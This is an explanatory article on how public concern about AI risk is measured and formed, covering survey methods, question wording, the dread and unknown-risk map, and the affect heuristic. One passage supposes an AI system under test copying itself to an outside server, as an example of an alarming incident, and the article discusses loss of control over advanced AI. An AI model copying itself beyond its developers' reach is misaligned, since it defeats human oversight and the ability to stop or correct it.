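# How public perception of AI risk forms and how it constrains safety policy

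## How concern about AI is defined and measured

Public perception of AI risk is the set of judgements that non-specialists make about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers distinguish risk perception, a person's own judgement of how dangerous something is, from calculated risk, such as an engineer's estimate of how often a part fails. The dangers range from present harms, which already exist or are close (job loss, fraud, bias, misinformation), to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity.

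Researchers study where public concern about AI comes from and whether it lets governments adopt safety measures, blocks those measures, or directs them at some risks and away from others.

There are four competing explanations of why people worry about AI. The first is that people react to qualities of the hazard, especially how dreadful and unfamiliar it seems. The second is that people start with a general good or bad feeling about AI, which then shapes what they believe about its risks and benefits. The third is that people adopt beliefs about AI that fit their group's values or follow cues from their party's leaders. The fourth is that events cause concern, and the news coverage that follows raises or lowers it. All four could be partly right. Most of the evidence for choosing among them comes from surveys, and survey results are hard to interpret without knowing what the pollsters asked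 and whom they asked.

### Five things that "concern" can mean

People who tell a pollster they are concerned about AI may mean any of five things. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think a harm is, and perceived severity is how bad they think it would be. Worry is how troubled they feel when they think about it. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Policy support is whether they favor a particular measure, which also depends on what it would cost and whether they trust the people who would run it.

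An invented respondent, Dana, a nurse of fifty, shows how far the five can come apart.

| What the pollster measures | Question | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years? | About 3 in 100 |
| Perceived severity | How bad would it be? | 10 out of 10 |
| Worry | How often did it trouble you last month? | Never |
| Salience | Which issues will decide your vote? | Rent, hospital staffing, schools |
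| Support for a policy | Should AI companies have to pass safety tests before a release? | Strongly support |

Dana's answers are consistent. She sees an AI catastrophe much as people see a house fire, which they consider unlikely but terrible, seldom think about, and still want smoke alarm laws to guard against. A pollster would count her as alarmed if the poll asked only about severity, but as calm if it asked only about worry. A politician would be wrong to infer her vote from her support for testing. Her answers also depend on the harm. If the question were about AI replacing the billing clerks at her hospital, where her sister works, she might put the likelihood at 80 in 100 and the severity at only 4 out of 10, yet lose sleep over it.

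Many questionnaires blur these distinctions. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, asked how "concerned or worried" people were about possible outcomes of AI, which combines a judgement and an emotion in one item. It used separate questions for support for AI development and for the balance of risks and benefits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who sees both great promise and great danger in AI may choose the middle of that scale, and so may someone who expects AI to matter very little.

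When pollsters ask separately about AI's effects on society and on respondents themselves, people report more concern about society. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed largely the same American adults twice, 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs over the next ten years, but only 29% worried about losing their own job or hours to it. Part of that gap exists because 30% of those asked about their own job were not working; among the rest, about 41% worried. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, found a similar gap using questions that did not depend on employment. In that survey, 48.6% placed AI on the top two steps of a five-step risk scale for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. A headline could therefore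 fairly report that either half or a quarter of Americans see AI as a serious risk, depending on which question it used.

Whether people see AI as a risk to society or to themselves probably affects how salient the issue is to them. In a conversation published by the political magazine The Argument, its data director Lakshya Jain and the commentator Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that a danger stays theoretical to voters until it reaches their own lives.

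### Who answers a survey, and how precise it is

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For example, a Fox News (2026) poll on AI drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually for pay, and the pollster can then use quotas or weights to make the group resemble the census population. Opt-in samples are cheaper and much more common. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) used AI SHARE, a database of AI survey questions from 2014 to 2023, and found that only 18% of the surveys used probability samples. Another 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

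Weights can correct only for the differences a pollster has measured. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions in late 2024 to 1,099 Americans from commercial panels, balanced to the census, and to 1,510 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Although they used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, was 66% in the panel sample and 57% on Prolific, where people also saw less risk in AI. Age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably account for the gaps, so reweighting would not have closed them. Because the panels were also commercial, the comparison shows that the source of respondents matters but not which figure is right.

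The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from questioning a sample instead of everyone. For a share near 50% in a simple random sample of n people, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 3.1 percentage points for a thousand people. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. Weighting multiplies the margin by the square root of a number called the design effect. Annenberg's summer survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, which raises the margin from 2.7 points to 3.5. For the survey's 157 political independents, the same calculation gives about 10 points, so most claims about what independents think about AI are close to guesswork when they rest on one poll.

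Between Annenberg's spring and summer 2026 survey waves, the share of respondents expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%. Given the margin of error, the change could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2, so opinion may not have changed. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, which is a real shift because the interval of 7 to 17 points excludes zero.

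### Answers that come from the questionnaire

Some respondents agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the psychologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%. This bias makes agree/disagree items hard to interpret. Eom and colleagues found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and that 51.7% agreed it will have valuable ones. People may well believe both, but a habit of agreeing would also raise both figures, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the responses to these items.

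Other respondents have no view and form one on the spot. The polling company Ipsos regularly asks Britons about a politician who does not exist. In 2022, 12% said they knew at least a fair amount about this person, according to Dreksler and colleagues. The political scientist John Zaller argues that people answer by averaging whatever considerations are on their minds, which would also explain why the order of questions matters. A "don't know" option lets such people say they have no view, but only 11% of the questions in AI SHARE had one.

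How pollsters treat undecided respondents can distort comparisons. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, the share of people who felt unable to judge any of the six questions ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and outright non-response was below 3% in every country. If pollsters exclude the undecided, the Chinese percentages describe nearly the whole sample, while the French ones describe people with firmer opinions. In *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), its survey on AI, Pew Research Center merged "don't know" answers with refusals, so readers cannot tell how many people were unsure and how many declined to answer.

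Most people seem to have loose leanings on AI rather than made-up opinions. Annenberg asked the same people twice, four months apart, what impact they expected AI to have on the country. The correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect relation and purely random answers would give a result near 0.

### How wording turns 42% into 71%

In spring 2026 Annenberg asked whether AI's impact on the United States over ten years would be positive, negative or equal. Forty-two percent said negative, 17% positive and 32% equal, while 9% were not sure. The Institute for Family Studies, in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked voters which of four labels came closest to their view of AI. "A big threat" drew 36%, "concerning" 35%, "intriguing" 21% and "exciting" 8%. The institute combined the first two and reported that 71% held a negative view.

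Removing everyone who said "equal" or "not sure" from Annenberg's figures leaves 42 negative answers for every 17 positive ones, so 71% of the remaining answers (42 of 59) are negative. The exact match with the institute's figure must be partly luck, because the institute polled voters and Annenberg polled all adults, and because a person who expects more good than harm from AI can still find it concerning. But the calculation shows that the missing middle option could account for the whole gap, even if the two groups hold the same opinions. The 71% measures which way people lean when they have to pick a side, while 42% is the better figure for how many give a negative answer when they can also say "equal" or "not sure".

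Answers to policy questions are at least as sensitive to how they are asked, and the polls' sponsors often have a stake in the result. In November 2025 Congress was considering whether to block US states from passing their own AI laws. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology trade association TechNet, asked voters to choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own", with no "don't know" option. The single policy won by 71% to 29%. When the question was repeated after a series of agree/disagree statements, nearly all favorable to a national standard, support rose to 75%. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking the states, asked about adding a ban on state AI laws to a military spending bill. Its *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* found 57% against, 19% in favor and 24% unsure. When YouGov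 (2025) asked nearly 15,000 adults a plainer question about blocking state laws, with no mention of a military bill, roughly a third were in favor, roughly a third were against and 30% were unsure.

Each poll produced a result that suited its sponsor. The results do not strictly conflict, since a voter can want one national law and still object to Congress overriding state laws before there is one. But quoting either poll alone as "what Americans think about state AI laws" gives a very incomplete account. Sponsored polls draw similar complaints across the political spectrum. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accused the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to test Democratic messages about AI, but conceded that the public's economic anxieties were real.

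Some changes in wording make no difference. *Appendix C*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's data annex to an early American survey, reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to read about "AI", "robots" or both. The term used did not change their answers on whether the technology needs careful management. What people picture when they read the term may matter more. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Among those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also thought about society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. This is a small study on a company's own blog, and people may have adjusted their reasons afterwards, but the split fits the gap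 in the larger surveys between views of AI's effects on society and on oneself.

### What each type of study can show

Most research on AI opinion is correlational, meaning it shows which answers go together. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for AI regulation, controlling for factors such as income, education and political orientation. "Predict" here refers to a statistical association, which could have several explanations. Seeing more risk might lead people to want regulation, people who already want technology companies regulated might rate AI as riskier, or a general distrust of big business might produce both answers. The researchers presented the work as an exploratory baseline.

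Framing experiments give stronger evidence about causes because participants are randomly assigned to read different messages. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. The positive account made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. Such messages can therefore change opinion, at least for the length of a survey. The experiment doesn't show whether they produced the opinions people already held, or whether the effect would last through a week of ordinary news that included the opposite message.

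In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between two invented policies whose features vary at random. One policy might combine an international agency, fines and compulsory safety tests, while the other has a national agency, no fines and voluntary tests. Because fines appear equally often alongside every other feature, the difference between how often people choose policies with fines and policies without them shows how much fines raise or lower support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used this design and measured perceived risk before the experiment began, so that the invented policies could not influence those answers. The method is good at ranking features but poor at showing whether people want any policy at all, because respondents have to choose one of each pair and their choice has no consequences for them.

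### What researchers have asked often and what they have asked rarely

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments, so most of this literature can describe concern better than it can explain it. The most common subject was AI in general (39%), followed by security and healthcare (10 to 12% each). Almost none of the publications covered artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental tasks. As a result, academic evidence on extinction risk is thin, and commercial polls get more weight than their methods deserve.

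In the public opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues analysed from the AI SHARE database, 88% of questions were about what people know or believe about AI, 7% about what they do and 4% about what they feel. Worry is therefore among the least studied of the five meanings of "concern", although one of the four explanations depends on feeling. About three quarters of the questions were put only to people in the Global North, and 31% only to Americans. The database ends in 2023, before most people had much experience with AI.

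There is even less evidence on politics. Dreksler and colleagues' open questions include how attitudes to AI will affect voting and how the public will weigh AI against other issues. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) adds that researchers now regularly survey the public and AI experts, but relatively few have surveyed the politicians and officials who would have to act.

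## The view that dread and unfamiliarity produce concern

The oldest of the four explanations dates from the 1970s, when the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues in Oregon studied why people fear some technologies much more than the death tolls warrant. They concluded that people respond to what a hazard is like as well as to how many people it kills. A hazard is high in dread risk if it seems catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and frightening, and high in unknown risk if it seems new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. AI could plausibly be high in both.

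### How researchers map hazards

Fischhoff and Slovic were responding to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who argued in 1969 that economic and accident data reveal which risks a society accepts. Starr estimated that people tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefits, such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led researchers to ask people directly about risks. In this approach, called the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

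The first such study, in 1978, recruited 76 people through the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each one, giving 10 points to the least risky and scoring the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become.

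Finally, participants rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the procedure online in 2013 with 75 Americans. Their participants gave nuclear power average ratings of 5.97 for catastrophe and 5.28 for dread, and gave bicycles 2.33 and 1.61.

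The next step is to average each hazard's ratings across participants and see which qualities rise and fall together across the 30 hazards. In the 2013 data, the hazards that people dreaded were usually also the ones they thought most likely to kill (a correlation of 0.75). Involuntary hazards tended to seem uncontrollable (0.80), and hazards that the people exposed understood poorly tended to be new (0.86). With this much overlap, nine numbers per hazard are more than anyone needs. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that finds a small number of dimensions that can reproduce the correlations. With two dimensions, a hazard's standardized rating on any quality is

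rating = a × D + b × U + e

where D and U are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions, a and b show how strongly that quality reflects each dimension, and e is whatever the two dimensions miss. The calculation does not name the dimensions. Researchers do that by looking at which qualities have a large a or a large b.

A 1978 study found that perceptions of hazards varied along two dimensions. The first, dread risk, combined catastrophic potential, fatality and gut-level dread. The second, unknown risk, combined newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor knowledge of the risk. Later studies, including *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), also linked dread risk to lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits, and unknown risk to effects that people cannot observe. On a map of hazards plotted along these dimensions, nuclear reactors and DNA technology are high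 on both, while bicycles and power mowers are low on both.

### What the map predicts

Dread matters most for how risky something seems. "The higher a hazard's score on this factor, the higher its perceived risk," Slovic and colleagues write, adding that people also want the risk reduced more and regulated more strictly. How unknown or unfamiliar a hazard is matters much less. Across 30 hazards rated by 95 laypeople, perceived risk correlated at 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the chance of death, but only 0.24 with each of the two knowledge scales and 0.05 with familiarity.

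The best argument for this view is that ignorance of the death toll does not fully explain laypeople's fears. Laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths were fairly close to the technical ones, but when researchers asked the same people about "risk", catastrophe and threats to future generations also influenced their answers. Experts seemed to equate risk with expected deaths. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. Sjöberg (2006) disputes this contrast in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, arguing that experts judge risks much as the public does, except for the risks they are responsible for managing, which they rate as drastically smaller.

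The unknown dimension matters more after an accident. Slovic and colleagues use the term "signal potential", or signal value, for how much people learn from an accident about the chance of similar or worse ones. They asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents, including a bus that skidded on ice, killing 27 people, and a partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor core that killed one. The death toll predicted how much suffering the women thought an accident had caused, but not how much it would worry them or how much effort should go into preventing another. Those ratings depended on how informative the accident was about the hazard.

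In a second study, 78 students rated the signal value of an accident that killed one or two people, for 30 hazards from across the map. Signal value correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounts for about a third of the variation in signal value between hazards, unknown risk for half, and the two together for 85%. A hazard's place on the map is therefore a good guide to how people will react to its first small accident.

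For AI, the theory implies that harmless incidents can alarm people more than fatal ones. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a worker because someone removed a guard rail. People would learn little new about heavy machinery from the death. Suppose instead that an AI system under test copies itself to an outside server and hurts nobody. If people conclude that developers do not understand or control their systems, the copying incident should have greater signal value than the death.

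### Where AI belongs on the map

"Artificial intelligence" covers hazards that are too different to plot as one point on the map. The ratings below are invented to show how a respondent might score three of them on six qualities, where 7 is always the most alarming score.

| Quality (invented ratings) | Chatbot used at work | Automated weapons | Loss of control over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
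| Beyond the exposed person's control | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Involuntary | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Average, dread qualities** | **2.0** | **6.3** | **7.0** |
| Delayed | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hard to observe | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| New | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| **Average, unknown qualities** | **5.0** | **2.7** | **6.3** |

The chatbot's dread score is low because its users choose to open it, can check its answers and can close it. Its harms, such as a slow loss of skill or an error nobody notices, are delayed and hard to see. Voluntariness depends on who is answering, though, so the same product could be in different places on the map for different people. A recruiter who uses AI to screen job applications has chosen to do so, but the applicants have not, and they may never learn why they got no interview.

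Automated weapons should rate high on dread but fairly low on unfamiliarity, because their harm is immediate and visible. Loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it, rates near the top on both, so the theory predicts that people will call it a grave risk if a researcher asks them to think about it.

It is less clear whether they think about it otherwise. Choosing to use chatbots and feeling in control of them encourage complacency. Delay and invisibility probably encourage complacency about loss of control over AI too, even though both raise its unknown score. Nothing in daily life reminds people of a future danger they cannot see. Among the original 30 hazards, delay had a correlation of only 0.09 with perceived risk.

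The scales also measure what people think a harm would be like, but not whether they think it will happen. Dana, the invented nurse who thinks an AI catastrophe would be terrible but is unlikely, could agree with every number in the right-hand column and still be calm.

### How people rate generative AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) tested this view directly in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they recruited 300 Italian workers through Prolific, about half of them in information technology (IT). Participants rated the overall risk of seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, then rated each hazard on five qualities related to dread and four related to unfamiliarity.

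| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard but had the second-lowest perceived risk, which counts against the idea that unfamiliarity produces concern. Carbone and colleagues place AI in the quadrant of the map where both dread and unknown risk are high, but its dread score was fourth among the seven hazards and barely above their average of 4.35.

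The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. Malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft are attacks by definition, while the questionnaire described generative AI as a tool that produces text, images and video. Internet browsing is the closest match to AI, which scored higher on all three measures. One of the dread items also asked whether the consequences are fatal, which makes little sense for a stolen password. This may explain why crimes with risk scores above 6 had only moderate dread scores. The original scales have the same limitation because their designers told people to think about the risk of dying, so they fit automated weapons much better than job loss or biased decisions.

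Carbone and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups:

- "Vigilant Realists" (12%) found digital threats serious but felt they understood them.
- "Under-concerned Optimists" (32%) had low scores for both dread and unknown risk.
- "Anxious & Uncertain" participants (25%) had high scores for both.
- "Concerned Bystanders" (30%) were fairly uncertain but took the fewest precautions online.

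The groups overlap a great deal. The grouping scored 0.10 on a common measure of how cleanly people fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1. Scores near 0 mean that many people could as easily belong to a neighboring group, so the four profiles are better read as regions of a continuum than as distinct types of people. An IT company that employs one of the researchers paid for the study. The sample included only employed Italian speakers, so the study is not evidence of how the wider Italian public, or people elsewhere, see AI.

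### Does familiarity lower concern?

There is only weak evidence that people grow calmer as they learn about AI and use it, as they should if unfamiliarity produces concern. Among the Italian workers, those who dreaded generative AI more saw it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those who found it more mysterious did not (−0.05).

AI was unfamiliar even to people with technical knowledge. IT staff made up 78% of the Vigilant Realists, and this group's unknown score was 4.07 for generative AI but only 1.98 for phishing. All four groups found AI the least familiar of the seven hazards. Knowledge of computers also did not determine how much people dreaded AI. The Vigilant Realists and the Under-concerned Optimists rated their own expertise at similar levels (4.89 and 4.60), but the Vigilant Realists dreaded AI more (4.67 compared with 4.12).

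Between 1978 and 2013, the 30 activities came to seem less new and better understood, both by science and by the people exposed to them, but average dread barely moved, from 2.85 to 2.84. In 2013, nuclear power was more than half a century old and still had the second-highest perceived risk, after handguns. The comparison is rough because Fox-Glassman and Weber could not question the same people twice, and their online sample differed from the League's members. But it suggests that a technology can remain just as frightening after decades of familiarity have made it less mysterious.

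A much larger study raises doubts about whether unknown risk is a separate dimension. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) created the Basel Risk Norms, which contain ratings of 1,004 hazards, including artificial intelligence. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky the hazards were, and another of 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities. A single dimension dominated the results and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and poor knowledge were associated with the first dimension, which also included dread, at least as strongly as with the second. The two-dimensional map may therefore depend partly on which hazards a study includes.

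People finished these ratings in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the ratings cannot show what changed once people started using chatbots. The American survey *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* lists earlier use of a large language model among the main factors associated with concern about AI's outcomes. Other factors were trust in science, gender and whether people favored precaution or unrestricted innovation.

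Using a chatbot might reassure people, or it might alarm them by showing how often the chatbot is wrong and how much of their job it can do. People who already dislike AI may also avoid it, in which case users would be calmer than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind. To separate these possibilities, researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for several months, then compare the two halves. Gallup has found knowledge of AI and negative views of it rising together across the American public, which does not support the idea that familiarity reassures people.

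### Whether averages hide the individual

The main objection to the psychometric paradigm is that it relies on averages. According to *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, the qualities of hazards explain only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, and the method's apparent success is a "statistical illusion" that comes from analyzing mean ratings. Sjöberg adds that many studies have reproduced the results only because nearly all used the same misleading method.

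Averaging ratings across people can make dread appear to explain more of their individual judgments than it does. Suppose that differences in dread between hazards give people's risk ratings a variance of 1, and that personal quirks unrelated to dread add a variance of 4. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in single ratings. If a researcher first averages the ratings of 76 people, the quirks largely cancel out and their variance shrinks to 4/76, or about 0.05. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%, of the variation in the averages.

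Both percentages are correct. The 95% concerns why the public as a whole finds one hazard riskier than another, while the 20% concerns single judgements by individual people. Averages are therefore suitable for explaining why Americans fear automated weapons more than spam filters, but nearly useless for explaining why one nurse worries about AI and her colleague does not.

Slovic and colleagues had tested this themselves by reanalysing the ratings of their 95 laypeople. For one hazard at a time, they checked whether people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.68 when they had compared hazards with one another. They described this as "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals and suggested reasons why the figure might be too low. Careless answers distort individual ratings more than averages, and people use rating scales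 differently. Also, if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some see it as riskier than others do. Gardner and colleagues avoided that last problem by questioning 367 people with very different views of nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, car wash attendants and nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships among individuals.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates the relationships, but note that most studies that stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so it is unclear which change weakened the results. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), found that the standard dimensions explained individual judgements better than researchers had thought.

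The Italian study shows the same drop for digital hazards. The correlation between dread and perceived risk is about 0.75 across the average ratings of its seven hazards. Among individuals rating generative AI, it was 0.47, so dread accounted for 22% of the variation in their perceived risk. The critics' figure of 20% seems about right for AI. That is a respectable result in survey research for one quality of one hazard, but it leaves most of the disagreement between people unexplained.

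Some of the concern that dread and unfamiliarity don't explain may have little to do with AI. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI in an August 2024 Pew survey. Six questions covered specific concerns, and the other three covered excitement, trust and regulation. The groups were "AI Ambivalent" (11%), "Moderate Skeptics" (18%), "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%) and "Extreme Alarm" (29%). Respondents did not rate how much they dreaded AI or how new it seemed to them, so the groups do not show where AI falls on those two scales.

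The groups that worried more about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other familiar road dangers as bigger problems where they lived. The qualities of AI would not explain that. Rafe and colleagues read it as evidence that people's worldviews shape their response to danger in general. But some people may also choose strong answers to every question, which would produce much the same pattern.

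The map does better as a description of the public as a whole. In the 2013 replication, people ranked the 30 hazards by risk in a similar order to 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), although the sample was more varied and 35 years had passed. Dread had more influence than before, and lack of control and involuntariness had become a larger part of it. These are two of the qualities on which loss of control over AI would score highest.

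In the 1978 study, people wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. The 2013 replication found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance. If the 2013 result is right, a public that sees AI as very risky will not necessarily demand that it be made safer. But some of the 2013 figures are hard to believe. Participants who had judged risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer on average, yet found handguns, which they rated riskiest, acceptable as they were. An error in matching answers to hazards could produce this pattern, so the result needs another replication.

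### What the scales leave out

Because researchers choose the qualities that participants rate, participants may endorse concerns they would never have raised themselves. When another team asked open questions about industrial hazards, nobody mentioned future generations, although people had shown concern for them when a questionnaire listed the topic. The scales can also omit things people care about. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, argues that a sense of tampering with nature is an important influence on whether people accept a technology, and that the standard model leaves it out. Some objections to AI may be of this kind. For example, a person can think it wrong to build a machine that imitates a dead relative without believing that the machine will hurt anyone.

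In the Basel study, the nine qualities explained 82% of the differences in average perceived risk between hazards. When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words people associate with each hazard, the figure rose to 91%. What the nine qualities had missed included how common a word is, whether the word itself feels pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it brings to mind fear, anger, disgust or joy.

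## The view that general feelings about AI produce concern

People may judge a risk from their general feeling about its source, which would explain why pleasant and unpleasant associations help to predict how risky something seems. Someone who feels good about AI would then think it safer and more useful than someone who feels bad about it, even if both had read the same news. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means the sense that something is good or bad.

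### Why people link risk to benefit

The riskier people find something, the less benefit they usually see in it, as *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) notes. The paper argues that risk and benefit are separate matters. The pleasure of roller-skating, for example, has little to do with the chance of hitting a car. Across the things people actually do, the two should if anything rise together, because societies tend to ban what is both dangerous and useless but accept danger in something as useful as a car.

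*The inverse relation between risks and benefits* reports that people in the 1978 study of 30 hazards judged motorcycles and nuclear power very risky and of very little benefit, and vaccinations the reverse. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in areas from health to finance, whether people rated risk and benefit together or separately. Some of this pattern may reflect accurate judgments, since smoking is dangerous and does little good.

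In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the pattern depended on whether people liked the hazard. Finucane, working with both of them, proposed that the images in people's minds carry positive and negative "tags", and that people use these feelings to judge both risk and benefit. This is much quicker than recalling and weighing the evidence.

Dread is also a feeling, and Slovic helped develop both accounts, but they lead to different predictions. The affect heuristic predicts that news that nuclear power reduces oil imports will make people like nuclear power more and therefore find it less risky. If perceived risk depends instead on qualities such as potential for catastrophe and lack of control, the news should not change it, because oil imports have no bearing on those qualities.

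### Experiments on nuclear power, gas and food preservatives

Finucane and colleagues first tried to make people rely on their feelings by hurrying them. They asked 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, for their risk and benefit to Australian society. They gave 28 of the students 5.2 seconds per item and let the other 26 take as long as they liked. The correlation between risk and benefit within each student's ratings averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it.

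That difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one). The time pressure was also mild. Hurried students took 101 seconds to complete the risk ratings instead of 127, or roughly a second less per item. The gap was larger when students were compared with one another on each hazard separately, with an average correlation of −0.37 under pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. But correlations from fewer than 30 students are very rough, and the gap was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items.

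The experiment counts against one rival explanation, that people weigh risks against benefits and report the overall balance whether a researcher asks about risks or benefits. Weighing them takes thought, so under this explanation time pressure should have weakened the link between the two answers.

The more important experiment tested the prediction about news directly. Finucane and colleagues had 213 or 219 students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives both numbers) rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read that all three technologies had high risk, and the others read that they had low risk, high benefit or low benefit. Texts about risk did not discuss benefit, and texts about benefit did not discuss risk. The low-risk text on nuclear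 power described a good safety record and federal inspectors at every plant. After students read it, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had told them nothing about benefits.

Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. Reading a text moved the rating it was meant to move in only half of the 657 cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The full pattern that the affect heuristic predicts therefore appeared in about 23% of all cases.

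Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, registered their plans in advance and repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Each text described either risk or benefit, and three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect on ratings of the other.

| What people read | Predicted effect | Average change on a 10-point scale |
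|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

They also report correlations of −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the British between the shift in the rating a text was about and the shift in the other rating. These correlations compare 12 group results (four kinds of text for each of three technologies), so they have the same weakness as the averages in dread research. The changes in the table, of one point or less, are a better guide to how much such news changes people's ratings.

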